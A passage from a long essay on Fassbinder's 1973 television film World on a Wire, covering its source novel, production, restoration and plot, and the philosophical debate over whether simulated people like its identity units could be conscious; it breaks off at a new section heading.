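# Fassbinder's World on a Wire (1973) and conscious beings inside a simulation

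## What is World on a Wire, and where did it come from?

*World on a Wire* (in German, *Welt am Draht*) is a two-part science-fiction film that Rainer Werner Fassbinder directed for West German television in 1973. Its hero, Fred Stiller, works at a research institute whose computer, Simulacron, runs an artificial world with more than 9,000 simulated inhabitants, called "identity units". All but one of them believe their world is real. Stiller becomes head of the project after his predecessor dies in odd circumstances, and he gradually discovers that his own world is also a simulation, controlled by people in a world above. The film came out thirty years before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his argument about whether we live in a computer simulation.

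Fassbinder (1945–1982) made more than forty films and died at 37. Most people know him for socially critical melodramas such as *Ali: Fear Eats the Soul* and *The Marriage of Maria Braun*. *World on a Wire*, which he made at 27, is his only work of science fiction. The Cologne broadcaster WDR paid for it. WDR had already worked with him on *Eight Hours Don't Make a Day*, a five-part series about a working-class family, and the series had divided West German viewers. His co-writer, Fritz Müller-Scherz, told the Los Angeles Times' *Indie Focus* that *World on a Wire* had the same theme as all Fassbinder's films: "power, dependence, manipulation and the exploitation of feelings."

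### Galouye's novel and its forerunners

The story comes from a paperback by the American writer Daniel F. Galouye, published in 1964 as *Simulacron-3* in the United States and as *Counterfeit World* in Britain. *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye* (Yoke, 2019) gives the full plot. In 2034, Douglas Hall returns from sick leave to find that the businessman Horace Siskin has made him director of a firm that samples public opinion. The firm has a new computer with an electronic population inside it. Instead of sending pollsters to question real people, the firm can watch how simulated people react, which makes prediction much easier and will put the pollsters out of work. Siskin also wants Hall to reprogram the computer to present Siskin as the ideal candidate for president.

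People and objects start to disappear, someone tries to kill Hall, and he comes to believe that his predecessor, Hannon Fuller, was murdered. An old friend and teacher diagnoses paranoia, but Hall concludes that his own world is a simulation, like the one in the machine. Fuller's daughter Jinx, with whom he has fallen in love, confirms it. She is a projection from the world above, and Hall is an electronic copy of the simulation's operator, a man in that world whom she once loved and who has become a sadist. At the end Hall saves his world but is fatally wounded. He wakes in Jinx's world in the operator's body, because she has switched the two minds in time for the operator to die in his place. Jinx says she will miss the operator's flair for inventing exotic names like "Pacific" and "Mediterranean", a joke that implies the reader's world is simulated too.

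Galouye was early with this idea, though he was not the first to write about people in a false world. Criterion's essay *World on a Wire*, by Ed Halter, places his book among the earliest extended treatments of virtual reality and suggests that it had perhaps one precedent among novels, Philip K. Dick's *Time Out of Joint* (1959). Dick's hero lives in a town that other people have staged around him, and he begins to suspect this when parts of it go wrong. Both the town and his body are physical rather than computer-generated.

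Shorter fiction had come closer. In Frederik Pohl's story "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), a town is used to test advertising campaigns, and its inhabitants have machine minds but do not know it. This is almost Galouye's premise, including the satire on market research, but Pohl's town is an intricate scale model, so his characters still live in a physical place. Stanisław Lem did away with the physical setting in 1961. His space traveller Ijon Tichy meets a Professor Corcoran, who keeps conscious artificial minds in boxes, each with its own artificial universe. Corcoran built them to explore the idea that reality itself might be like this. Lem comes closest of the three writers to the philosophical problem, but his minds are isolated from one another and do not form a society that anyone could poll.

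None of these stories has the combination in Galouye's book: a whole population sharing one computed world, a commercial reason for running it, and a man in charge who turns out to be in the same position as the people he studies. Slant Magazine's review *World on a Wire* points out that Dick had also published "We Can Remember It for You Wholesale" and "The Electric Ant", two harsher stories about unreal experience, a few years before Fassbinder's adaptation was broadcast. Brian Belovarac of Janus Films told the Los Angeles Times that the adaptation was "essentially the first film to depict a computer-generated virtual reality". Janus was distributing the film at the time, so he had an interest in saying so, but this narrower claim may well be right, since none of the earlier works above is a film.

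### Writing and shooting

Much of what is known about the production comes from interviews in the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation's *Presseheft* (press kit) for the film's 2010 restoration. Müller-Scherz recalls that Fassbinder brought him the novel and that both of them found it gripping. Fassbinder then told him to break the book down into a rough outline of numbered scenes, with about three sentences for each. They soon saw that the story would not fit into ninety minutes but carried on. According to the Harvard Film Archive's programme note *World on a Wire*, Fassbinder estimated that a faithful version would take more than three hours, which only a two-part television production allowed, and he proposed one to WDR.

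The two men wrote the script in Paris at weekends, since Fassbinder was also staging the play *Liliom* at the theatre in Bochum and producing another director's film. They sat at separate tables in a bistro somewhere near the opera house. Müller-Scherz would write some scenes, take them to Fassbinder and hurry back to start the next three. Fassbinder kept telling him to write less direct dialogue, because he did not want Müller-Scherz's wording to restrict him.

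Shooting ran from January to March 1973. The Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation counts 44 days, which Müller-Scherz remembers as lasting sixteen to eighteen hours each. In Simpson's interview *World on a Wire*, the assistant director, Renate Leiffer, gives the dates as 22 January to about 17 March, but counts not quite forty days, including the moves between Munich, Paris and Cologne. The crew shot on 16 mm film with almost no special effects, relying on mirrors, glass and existing buildings, most of them in Paris. Müller-Scherz says they needed a halfway futuristic setting and found it in new districts where the streets led nowhere and the houses had no front gardens, and in underground shopping arcades of a type Germans had not yet seen. The cameraman, Michael Ballhaus, gave the Los Angeles Times much the same reason. A University of Sydney blog post, *Welt am Draht (1972) World on a Wire*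 (2025), attributes the choice to lower costs. Müller-Scherz and Ballhaus seem more reliable, since they were there and the post's title misdates the film.

Filming in Paris was also a tribute to Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), which used the city's modern architecture to portray a city of the future. Fassbinder gave that film's star, Eddie Constantine, a small part. Strange Horizons describes the opening shot of *World on a Wire*, in which a car drives through soft sleet between buildings that are all vertical and horizontal lines, as a picture of a future "which is also Paris in the winter of 1973".

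The script alarmed Leiffer at first because it did not show which scenes belonged to the real world and which to the simulated one. The other departments had not checked, so she worked out a schedule herself. The crew needed it because they sometimes shot scenes from both worlds on the same day. She told Simpson that she began to wonder only afterwards whether she was simulated too, and that she was too busy to wonder for long.

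The national network ARD showed the first part, which runs 99 minutes, on 14 October 1973 and the second, which runs 106, on 16 October. (Cinema listings now tend to give 212 minutes in all, probably because prints run at 24 frames a second and German television ran at 25.) In a synopsis from that year, which the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation prints in English, Fassbinder wrote that the film takes place in an artificial world and an artificial time, and not in the past, the present or the future. He called it "a fiction, a hypothesis, a plan for further discussion." In a remark that appears in MoMA's *Rainer Werner Fassbinder's World on a Wire* (2010), he described it as a very beautiful story about a computer that can make projections of people. He said that anyone with such a computer has to ask whether he is a projection himself, and added, "Perhaps another, larger world has made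 us as a virtual one?" He considered this an old philosophical model that takes on "a certain horror" in the film.

*Die Welt*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the weekly *Die Zeit* and the listings magazine *Bild + Funk* all carried pieces about the film within days of the broadcast. But Juliane Lorenz, who heads the Fassbinder foundation, says that few reports or reviews survive from the time, and that Fassbinder hardly ever spoke about it once he had finished it.

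### What the film changed

Fassbinder and Müller-Scherz kept Galouye's plot but changed most of the surface details. Senses of Cinema's article *World on a Wire* regards the shift in period as the most important alteration. The novel is set in 2034 and has its own jargon of "reaction monitors" and "empathy couplings", while the film takes place in offices, hotels and shopping centres that a viewer in 1973 could have walked into. The film's institute has a broader purpose than the novel's polling firm, since its computer is meant to forecast social, economic and political developments. The corruption also changes, from Siskin's wish to be president in the novel to his counterpart Siskins's plan to sell the institute's research to industry in the film. This gives a larger role to the journalist Rupp, who hardly matters in the book but investigates the deal in the film. The table compares the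 two versions with *The Thirteenth Floor*, a 1999 American film of the same story.

| | *Simulacron-3* (1964) | *World on a Wire* (1973) | *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | Douglas Hall | Fred Stiller | Douglas Hall |
| Dead predecessor | Hannon Fuller | Henri Vollmer | Hannon Fuller |
| Woman from the world above | Jinx Fuller | Eva Vollmer | Jane Fuller |
| Hero's own world | The year 2034 | No stated date; looks like the early 1970s | Los Angeles in 1999 |
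| World in his computer | A population for opinion research | A society for forecasting | Los Angeles in 1937 |

The film also leaves reality less settled. Senses of Cinema observes that Galouye clearly separates the authentic world from the counterfeit ones, and his hero ends up in the authentic one. Fassbinder makes the worlds look alike, and the article interprets Stiller's final move upward as entry into another simulation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Welt Am Draht* instead places our reality at the middle level in the novel and the top level in the film. The entry considers the film no less threatening despite this seemingly more comforting arrangement, because any of the film's levels might be exchanged for any other.

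### Disappearance and return

WDR repeated the film once, three years after the first showing and again in prime time. After that it more or less vanished. The Los Angeles Times blames a problem with the rights to the novel. According to Lorenz, cinemas and festivals also couldn't show the film because WDR had no prints, only the 16 mm originals and some magnetic tapes for broadcasting. The originals were on reversal film, a cheap stock that yields a positive image directly and leaves no negative. When Lorenz looked at them in 1993, the colours had faded towards red and yellow, and she had them copied onto 35 mm at once.

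World on a Wire was not fully restored until the second half of 2009. Technicians scanned the original reels, and Ballhaus supervised the work, which included regrading the colours and slightly darkening the corners of some shots. The restored version opened at the Berlin film festival on 14 February 2010, was shown at the Museum of Modern Art in New York that April, and had its first public showing in Los Angeles in 2011.

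The film has been shown regularly since. A New York cinema ran a 35 mm print in August 2025 as part of a cyberpunk season, according to Paris Theater's *World on a Wire* (2025). The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, screened it in Toronto in March 2026, and Akimbo's *GOETHE FILMS* (2026) presents it as a film for a time when "digital simulations blur with lived experience". Academy Museum's programme note *World on a Wire (Welt am Draht) in 35mm* also mentions the present fascination with artificial intelligence. The University of Sydney post, however, calls the film strange and criticises its "heavy-handed sexism".

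### The Thirteenth Floor, The Matrix and the question of influence

One later film, *The Thirteenth Floor*, certainly descends from Fassbinder's. Ballhaus, who had gone on to a career in Hollywood, learned that the rights to Galouye's novel were available and secured them just ahead of someone else. He meant to make a new version with modern techniques but never did, and eventually passed the rights to the director and producer Roland Emmerich. Emmerich produced the film with Marco Weber, and both had seen the 1973 broadcast. Josef Rusnak directed it, and Ballhaus is credited as executive producer. Senses of Cinema calls the remake insipid but faithful, and notes that it ends in reconciliation, as the novel does. Ballhaus told the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation that he was sorry it lacked the quality and force of the original.

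*The Thirteenth Floor* opened two months after *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis' film about a computer-generated world whose inhabitants do not know it is simulated. People often say that *World on a Wire* influenced *The Matrix*, but the resemblance, though obvious, is fairly general. The people in *The Matrix* have biological bodies outside the simulation, while most of Fassbinder's characters have none. *The Matrix* also makes its two worlds look different and sets evil machines against a human resistance. In *World on a Wire*, as *Senses of Cinema* argues, no single villain is behind the control, and the real world looks like the simulated one.

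There is very little evidence that *World on a Wire* influenced *The Matrix*. Most of the institutions that link the films word the connection cautiously. MoMA says that *The Matrix* "touches on similar issues", and the German Federal Cultural Foundation, which helped pay for the restoration, says that Fassbinder's film anticipated it. The Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation press kit does include the stronger claim that the film "may have been the inspiration", but this is a quotation from an anonymous YouTube comment that also credits the film with inspiring *Blade Runner* and *Star Trek*.

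The Wachowskis would also have had few chances to see the film. According to MoMA, it had been shown in America only once before 2010, at the museum's 1997 Fassbinder retrospective. The University of Sydney post includes its author's recollection of seeing it as a graduate student at a foreign-film night in Montréal, which would be hard to reconcile with Lorenz's account of the missing prints unless a copy existed that she did not know of. So a few people in North America could have seen it before 1999, and one of the Wachowskis may have, but there is no record of it. Galouye's novel had been on sale in English since 1964, and Dick's stories were even easier to find. Those books could account for the likeness without Fassbinder's film, and until someone produces a script note or an interview that mentions the film, *The Matrix* is better described as a later treatment of the same idea.

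## How do the film's simulated worlds work?

The Institute for Cybernetics and Futurology, where Stiller works, makes its forecasts by watching how the artificial society inside Simulacron develops. This works only if the society's members, called identity units, behave as real people would, and according to the Fassbinder Foundation's *Welt am Draht (World on a Wire)*, their makers modelled them on humans. The project is behind schedule. In the film's opening line, quoted in the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation press kit, a speaker calls Simulacron only "conditionally ready for operation".

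Some people want to use the forecasts to improve living conditions, and others, such as the steel company Hartmann, want to know more than their competitors. Hartmann wants information about steel production over the next twenty years, according to Wilhelm Roth's synopsis *Welt am Draht* on the German film site filmportal.de. Siskins, the head of the institute, is secretly willing to supply it, but Stiller is not.

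The units build roads, listen to music, eat, make love and have children, as Stiller tells the secretary Gloria in a conversation that appears in TV Tropes's *World on a Wire*, a wiki page on the film's story devices. Gloria speaks of 10,000 people, presumably rounding up. Most or all of the adults never had a childhood, because the programmers created them fully grown and gave them false memories.

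Among the units, only the contact unit, number 0001, knows that his world is a simulation. The staff call him Einstein, and he reports on his world to the operators. Slant Magazine's reviewer notes that the forecasts rely heavily on his feedback. The institute's psychologist, Franz Hahn, helps monitor the sanity of the staff and the units, and several characters worry about what this knowledge may do to Einstein. The University of Sydney post describes several informed "spies" from the institute instead of one contact. The press kit and TV Tropes give only one, so the post may be counting staff who visit.

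### Visiting Simulacron and deleting a unit

An operator enters Simulacron by lying on a couch and putting on something like a motorcycle helmet with a visor, according to Moria Reviews' *World on a Wire (1973)*. The programmers call this "projection". According to TV Tropes, an operator can appear in the simulated world as himself, usually to talk to Einstein, or take over the mind and body of a unit who already lives there.

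Stiller's first visit is of the latter kind. He finds himself driving a truck and is amazed at how real everything seems. Then the words "Stiller zurückkommen" ("Stiller, come back") flash before his eyes, and he returns to the institute. Messerli (2024), in *fassbinder's lies*, describes the man whose body he borrows as an average truck driver. It is unclear what happens to the driver's mind during the visit.

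The film is also inconsistent about how visitors leave the simulation. On the truck drive, the institute calls Stiller back. On another visit he has to reach a telephone booth to leave, and he bullies a unit out of it. Jefferson Robbins (2012), in *Welt am Draht*, compares this scene with the telephone exits in *The Matrix*. Perhaps visitors need the booth only when they arrive as themselves rather than in a borrowed body, but that is a guess.

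Operators can also delete a unit. When one named Christopher Nobody attempts suicide, Stiller agrees to delete him to keep the simulation stable, and his colleague Fritz Walfang does so. According to TV Tropes, Nobody attempted suicide because he had realised he was living in a simulation. If so, Einstein was not the only unit who knew, and the institute cannot fully control what its units find out. Stiller enters the simulation to ask Einstein about what happened.

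### Vollmer's death and Lause's disappearance

At first, Vollmer, the inventor of Simulacron, is the only person at the institute who has discovered that their own world runs on a computer in a world above. The operators of that computer begin to interfere almost at once. Vollmer, agitated, tells the head of security, Günther Lause, that he knows something that could destroy the world. Slant Magazine's *Rainer Werner Fassbinder's World on a Wire on Criterion Blu-ray* describes how the camera retreats across the room and an industrial whine fills the soundtrack, so the audience does not hear what he knows. Soon afterwards Lause finds Vollmer dead in the computer room.

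The official explanation for Vollmer's death is suicide, which Turner Classic Movies' *World on a Wire* gives as fact, but Stiller does not believe it. Senses of Cinema leaves open whether Vollmer irradiated himself or someone else did it. Vollmer had pounding headaches before he died, and Stiller soon has them too. Eva later explains that Stiller's come on when an operator in the world above tries to take over his mind. If Vollmer's had the same cause, an operator could have made him kill himself, just as Stiller steered the truck driver. But Vollmer had already told Lause enough to make Lause dangerous too.

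A few days later, at a party in Siskins's house, Lause is about to pass this on to Stiller. Stiller looks away for a moment, and when he looks back Lause's chair is empty. Kali Wallace (2024) recounts in *World on a Wire* that Stiller calls the police and the press reports the disappearance. Then people suddenly start telling Stiller that they have never heard of Lause. The personnel database has no entry for him. Even Eva, supposedly his niece, does not recognise the name. A man named Hans Edelkern has Lause's job and insists that he has always had it, and that Stiller has dined with him and his wife.

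The operators can remove a man from a crowded room, change the files and give a whole institute new memories, but they do it rather badly. Most importantly, Stiller still remembers Lause. The police and the newspapers also have time to react before anyone forgets, and in the second part the journalist who wrote about Lause's disappearance finds a copy of the newspaper with his story in it.

This is odd, because the operators can alter Stiller's memory. He recognises Eva as Vollmer's daughter when he finds her in her father's study, and he believes they once had a romance, although she did not exist in his world until after Vollmer died. Someone has given him memories of Eva without removing his memories of Lause. The film's operator enjoys tormenting Stiller, so he may have left the memories of Lause on purpose, but a mistake would explain them just as well.

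Stiller then meets Lause again inside Simulacron, during what should have been a routine transfer. The operators could put Lause there because they control everything in Stiller's world, including the computer that runs Simulacron. It is less clear why they did, since they had gone to great trouble to erase him, and Simulacron was one of the few places where the only man who remembered him was likely to look.

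### Things go missing, and a load falls

The operators, or faults in their system, also affect objects and places. Vollmer left behind a drawing that Hahn interprets as Zeno's paradox, the ancient argument that swift Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start. The drawing vanishes while Stiller is studying it with Eva. At another point, complete darkness surrounds the car while Stiller is driving with her. The Berlin film festival's programme note *Welt am Draht* mentions a street that suddenly ends in nothingness.

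Messerli instead places the unfinished roads inside Simulacron, where he says they almost kill Stiller during the truck drive. Either the film has gaps at two levels or Messerli has put one at the wrong level. A gap in Stiller's own world would suggest that its operators, like the institute's programmers, build only as much scenery as they expect their units to need, though they might also have switched the road off.

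In one strange incident on a building site, a crane carrying a heavy load follows Stiller as he walks and halts above him when he stops to ask a woman for a light. She tells him she does not smoke. The load then falls and crushes her, and Stiller picks up her lighter, lights his cigarette and walks on. An operator may have been trying to kill Stiller. He speaks of an attempt on his life, but his colleagues answer that it was plainly an ordinary accident. Unlike erasing someone, staging an accident does not require changing anyone's memory afterwards.

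### Einstein in Walfang's body

Einstein wants to leave Simulacron and become human. He escapes by exchanging minds with Walfang and wakes up at the institute in Walfang's body. Accounts differ on how he does this. In one version, Stiller is the one visiting Simulacron when the exchange happens. According to TV Tropes, Einstein tricks Walfang into the exchange, off screen, while Walfang is visiting. The second version fits how the simulator works better, because it gives Einstein a connection to the man whose body he takes.

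Stiller realises that Einstein is in his friend's body and attacks him in the cafeteria. The first part ends with Einstein telling him that the world he takes for reality is "only a simulation model of the real world". This leaves a hole in the plot, because Einstein's job gives him knowledge of one world above his own, but he now knows of two. Vollmer, who had discovered the truth, could have told him about the second.

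The institute built its link to send operators down into Simulacron and did not foresee that a unit could use it to escape upward. The escape shows that minds in the film can move between bodies and levels. Günter Lamprecht plays Walfang, and then Einstein in Walfang's body.

### Stiller looks for a way out

For most of the second part, Stiller tries to prove what Einstein has told him. In notesonfilm1's *WORLD ON A WIRE/ WELT AM DRAHT*, José Arroyo mentions that Stiller worries his cigarette may be only someone's idea of a cigarette, and that his coffee may really be purple and look brown only because of the programming. Stiller hopes to settle the matter by finding or causing a "glitch" in the simulation, according to Kenny (2010), in *Out in the real world, in real time*. He already counts Lause's disappearance as one.

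He also programs an exact physical copy of Siskins into Simulacron, to suggest that someone in a world above theirs could have made them all in the same way. Siskins watches on a monitor as his double, in top hat and tails, sings a bawdy song in front of a chorus, and he is more amused than disturbed. The demonstration shows only that such copying is possible, which the institute already knew.

Hahn takes Stiller more seriously. Soon after Stiller convinces him, Hahn drowns when his car ends up in the water, and suspicion falls on Stiller for his death as well as Vollmer's. The operators thus get rid of a witness and set the police on Stiller. They rely heavily on the people around him. Siskins already wants him out of the way because of the steel deal, and his colleagues think he is ill, so many of his troubles would have happened without the operators. Stiller survives their more direct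 attempts, a falling tree and an explosion at his country house.

The film never makes quite clear why the operators don't simply delete Stiller, since they erased Lause in a second and Lause knew less. Stiller reasons that his world must have a contact unit, as Simulacron does, and starts to search for that person, which makes everyone around him still more wary. The contact turns out to be Eva. She tells him that she is the projection of a real Eva in the world above, not a unit, and that he is a copy of the man who runs the simulation there, who is also named Fred Stiller. She once loved the real Stiller, but power has driven him mad, and he enjoys tormenting his copy. He might well prefer a long pursuit to a quick deletion for that reason.

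Eva's account gives the film three levels:

| Level | Who lives there | Who runs it | Contact with the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulacron | More than 9,000 identity units | Stiller's institute | Einstein, an inhabitant who knows the truth |
| Stiller's world | Stiller, Siskins, Hahn and the rest of the institute | The other Fred Stiller | Eva, who visits from above |
| The world above | Eva and the other Fred Stiller | Nobody, according to Eva | None appears |

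At the end, the operator takes control of Stiller and walks him into a police ambush outside the institute. Just before the police shoot, Eva exchanges the two men's minds. The operator dies in his copy's body, and Stiller wakes up with Eva in the world above, in a body that looks exactly like his own. If TV Tropes is right about Walfang, both exchanges in the film happen while an operator is connected to a lower world. An operator who takes over a unit therefore risks his own mind, and Eva, who knows the system, takes advantage of this.

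### How the film shows its worlds

Viewers see Simulacron mainly on a bank of television screens in a computer room with reflective silver walls. Each screen shows a different part of the simulated world in ordinary black-and-white video, like security camera footage. In his Criterion essay, Ed Halter quotes Stiller's remark that the units are "like people on TV dancing for us". Karl-Heinz Vosgerau, who plays Siskins, told the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation that the footage of Siskins's double came from Peter Zadek's 1971 television production of a Sean O'Casey play, in which Vosgerau had played a military doctor.

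Simulacron looks artificial when the film shows it from outside, in black-and-white video on monitors. Once Stiller enters, the film shows the place as he experiences it. During the truck drive, the camera takes his position and shows an empty street through the windscreen. Until the message flashes up, nothing in the shot tells the audience which of the three worlds this is.

Mirrors and glass create the same uncertainty within a single room. The institute has banks of mirrors, transparent partitions and statues on mirrored pedestals, and when Stiller rests his head on his polished desk, it reflects his face. Ballhaus's camera often moves in full circles around the actors. Wallace describes a computer-room scene in which Siskins paces while his colleague Holm sits, and the camera turns until she can no longer tell the men from their reflections. Matthew Cheney makes a similar point in Strange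 Horizons and compares the viewer's difficulty to Stiller's. Moria Reviews' critic finds that the mirrors become more prominent as Stiller learns more.

Many of the actors behave like machines. Bystanders stare blankly, and a barman stands like a waxwork until he lunges forward to offer a drink. When Stiller fights Einstein in the cafeteria, the woman who works there hardly reacts, even when they smash a table. Ballhaus told the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation that everyone except the hero was an artificial figure, from the make-up and clothes to the way they looked and moved. Cheney connects some of this acting with Bertolt Brecht, the German playwright who used deliberately unnatural performance to keep audiences from getting lost in a story.

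This stiffness is a poor clue that Stiller's world is a simulation, because Fassbinder's characters often behave like this in films that contain no computers. Robbins suggests that he may be satirising a cold society. Robbins also notices that the units inside Simulacron react more naturally than the people above them, though they wear even heavier make-up. A viewer who sorted the levels by how human people seemed would therefore put them in the wrong order. Einstein, for example, is desperate to get out, and the man in the telephone booth is as indignant as anyone would be.

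The soundtrack is a better guide. Harsh electronic tones accompany Stiller's headaches and discoveries, so the audience can tell that something is wrong well before he understands it. The tones do not show which level a scene takes place on, so viewers still have to follow the story, noticing who has put on a helmet and whose mind is in which body.

It is hardest to tell which world is real at the end. Stiller and Eva are in an empty room, and when the automatic shutters open, the view outside is familiar, as Senses of Cinema points out. Nothing in the images marks this world as more real than the one Stiller has left, so the audience has only Eva's word for it. Cheney sees little reason to consider any information in the film entirely reliable.

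## Are the simulated people conscious, and what is owed to them?

The institute's staff usually talk about the identity units as machinery. Stiller compares them to people dancing on television. When Gloria asks him whether they aren't people, he replies, as quoted on TV Tropes, "To us, they're mere circuits. But to them..." and doesn't finish the sentence. According to the Fassbinder Foundation's synopsis, he knows that the units are produced electronically, yet they sometimes seem to him like real people.

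The simulated units behave like people, but this is weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems, because the institute built them to do what humans would do. Christopher Nobody attempts suicide after learning what he is. When Stiller catches Einstein in Walfang's body, Einstein begs and says that he wants to be a human being. An accurate imitation of a person would despair at such news and plead for a way out whether or not it felt anything. The synopsis suggests that units able to predict people so precisely may not differ from them, but they could behave as people do without having the same experience.

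### Stiller as evidence

Stiller himself is a better reason to think the units have inner lives. By the time Einstein tells him the truth, the audience has spent an hour and a half in his company. It has looked through his eyes on the truck drive and heard the piercing tones which, for Matthew Cheney in Strange Horizons, bring the pain in Stiller's head into the viewers' own reality. Then Einstein calls him "nothing but a mass of electrical circuits", which is almost what Stiller said about the units. The story thus supplies an argument:

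1. Stiller is conscious.
2. Stiller is a simulated person.
3. The units in Simulacron do not differ from Stiller in any way that matters to consciousness.
4. So the units in Simulacron are conscious too.

The plot supports the third step, although someone could object that Stiller is a copy of one particular man, while the institute made its units in bulk for forecasting, perhaps more crudely. Lause appears inside Simulacron as recognisably the same man, and Einstein's mind works well enough in Walfang's body for him to walk about the institute and hold a conversation. If minds can move between the two levels like this, they are probably much the same sort of thing.

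The first step is easier to challenge. A film can stipulate that a character has an inner life, just as it can stipulate time travel. That settles the matter within the story, but it is no evidence that a computer could really produce such a person. Fassbinder also could only show a simulated man by filming a living one, so viewers who feel sure that Stiller is conscious are looking at a conscious actor, Klaus Löwitsch.

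The argument can also be reversed. Anyone convinced that circuits cannot feel may accept the second and third steps and conclude that Stiller feels nothing either. Stiller could answer by appealing to his own experience, as Descartes did when he found he could not doubt his own existence. Robbins notes that Stiller murmurs "I am" in the final scene. But this answer can convince only Stiller, because an unconscious unit built on a human pattern would murmur the same words.

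### Pure sims and people plugged in

Much of the recent discussion about whether a computer could produce a conscious person concerns the work of David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an extract in *Nautilus* from his book *Reality+* (2022), he divides simulated beings into two main kinds. A "biosim" is a biological being outside the simulation who receives sensory inputs from it, like Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, whose body lies in a pod. A "pure sim", like Neo's opponent Agent Smith, exists wholly inside the simulation, including its brain.

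Chalmers counts most of the people in Galouye's novel as pure sims, and Fassbinder's identity units are pure sims too. Eva is a biosim when she visits Stiller's world, if her own world is not simulated. Stiller fits neither category neatly when he lies on the institute's couch, because he connects to Simulacron from outside, as a biosim would, but his own brain is part of a simulation one level up.

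Biosims have ordinary brains outside the simulation, so their consciousness poses no special puzzle. Chalmers temporarily sets the question of consciousness aside by concentrating on them. We can't do the same for the units, because they have no bodies outside the simulation. If the units are conscious, then some form of substrate neutrality must be true, meaning that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

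### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for substrate neutrality comes from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers assumes that substrate neutrality is false and tries to show that this has implausible consequences.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain has no experience, although each chip does exactly the job of the neuron it stands for.
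2. Now imagine a series of brains between the original and the copy. In each one, surgeons have replaced one more neuron with a chip that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs at the same times.
3. The original is fully conscious and the copy is not, so somewhere along the series experience must either stop suddenly or fade by degrees.
4. A sudden stop would be very odd, since a single neuron among billions would make all the difference.
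5. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series sees only a washed-out pink where she once saw bright red. But her brain's organisation is the same as before, so she still says that the red is bright, and apparently believes it.
6. It is very implausible that an attentive and rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. So experience does not fade, and the silicon copy is conscious.

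A companion argument addresses the possibility that the copy has a different kind of experience. If it did, switching a person back and forth between neurons and chips would flip her experience between red and blue without her noticing.

The weak point is in the last two steps. The chips reproduce whatever causes a person to speak, so she would report bright red no matter what had happened to her experience. Her report is therefore no evidence that her experience is unchanged, and the argument depends on the judgment that her mistake would be too strange to believe. Andreas Mogensen considers this the strongest argument for substrate independence, another name for the same view, but argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it can be resisted. He asks whether the right organisation would really be enough to make a system of beer cans and string conscious, an example from the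 philosopher John Searle.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only systems that share the fine organisation of a brain. The company Hartmann wants Simulacron to forecast steel production, which might need only a much simpler model of a person. The film never makes clear whether Vollmer's programmers simulated neurons or just habits and opinions, though the exchanges of minds suggest something close to a brain. According to Robbins, the units call themselves a bundle of electronic circuits. He regards this as a common technical slip in 1970s science fiction, because it attributes to the hardware a personality that belongs to the software. On Chalmers's view it is also a philosophical slip, since the circuits matter only for the pattern they carry out.

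### Godfrey-Smith's objection and Chalmers's reply

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, doubts that this pattern is enough. *Reality+* asks readers to suppose a perfect simulation of a brain, including every neuron and every relevant physical process. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) replies that "perfect" has no clear meaning here, because a simulation can only be more or less similar to the brain it copies. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, or two processes fall slightly out of step, the copy works a little differently.

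He then offers a guess about what produces experience in a brain, drawing on Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fruit flies at the University of Queensland. Neurons send each other sharp signals called spikes, and most computer models of the brain consist of these. But brains also have slower electrical rhythms that spread over large areas, as charged atoms move in and out of cells without setting off a spike. The rhythms make some spikes more likely and suppress others, and the spikes also affect the rhythms. A neuron may contribute to one group of cells if it fires at one moment and to another if it fires slightly later. If consciousness depends on this interplay, it depends on physical events that do not occur in a computer.

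A computer could still calculate what the rhythms would do, but Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this from having them. A program that rapidly writes new values into memory addresses represents an oscillation, but in his view nothing in the machine oscillates in the right way. He also rejects the assumption that behaviour would stay the same while surgeons replaced neurons with chips. At first a hand might move a millimetre differently, and the differences would grow with each replacement. Experience could change along with behaviour, slightly at first and then a lot.

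Chalmers (2024) replies to both points in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*. He drops the demand for perfection, since a simulated person has to be humanlike but need not exactly match any actual human. Brains are noisy, so any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, and the person would still have behaved sensibly. A simulation therefore only needs to be accurate to within that noise. As for the rhythms, the parts of a running computer really do affect one another, in patterns that can have the same structure as those among neurons. Chalmers thinks such a machine would replicate the structure as well as represent it. He thinks the real disagreement is over how much physical detail matters to consciousness.

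The point about noise works well against the objection about milliseconds, but less well against the one about rhythms, because Godfrey-Smith's claim there concerns the kind of process and not its precision. It also complicates the original argument, in which the organisation of the brain stayed exactly the same throughout, so no functional difference could accompany a change in experience. Once small differences are allowed, one could. Chalmers answers that the argument still works as long as nobody starts reporting that their experience is fading. He thinks real neuron replacement may come within decades and provide evidence, but that evidence would consist largely of patients' reports, which the chips would preserve even if their experience had faded.

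In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) responds that he was criticising a premise Chalmers had used, not claiming that simulated people would have to be perfect copies. He puts the chance that conscious, roughly humanlike sims are possible at 10%. Chalmers favours the view that they are possible but calls the biological view a serious possibility. Neither has shown whether Fassbinder's units could be conscious, so anyone deciding how to treat such beings would have to do so without knowing.

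### Deleting Christopher Nobody

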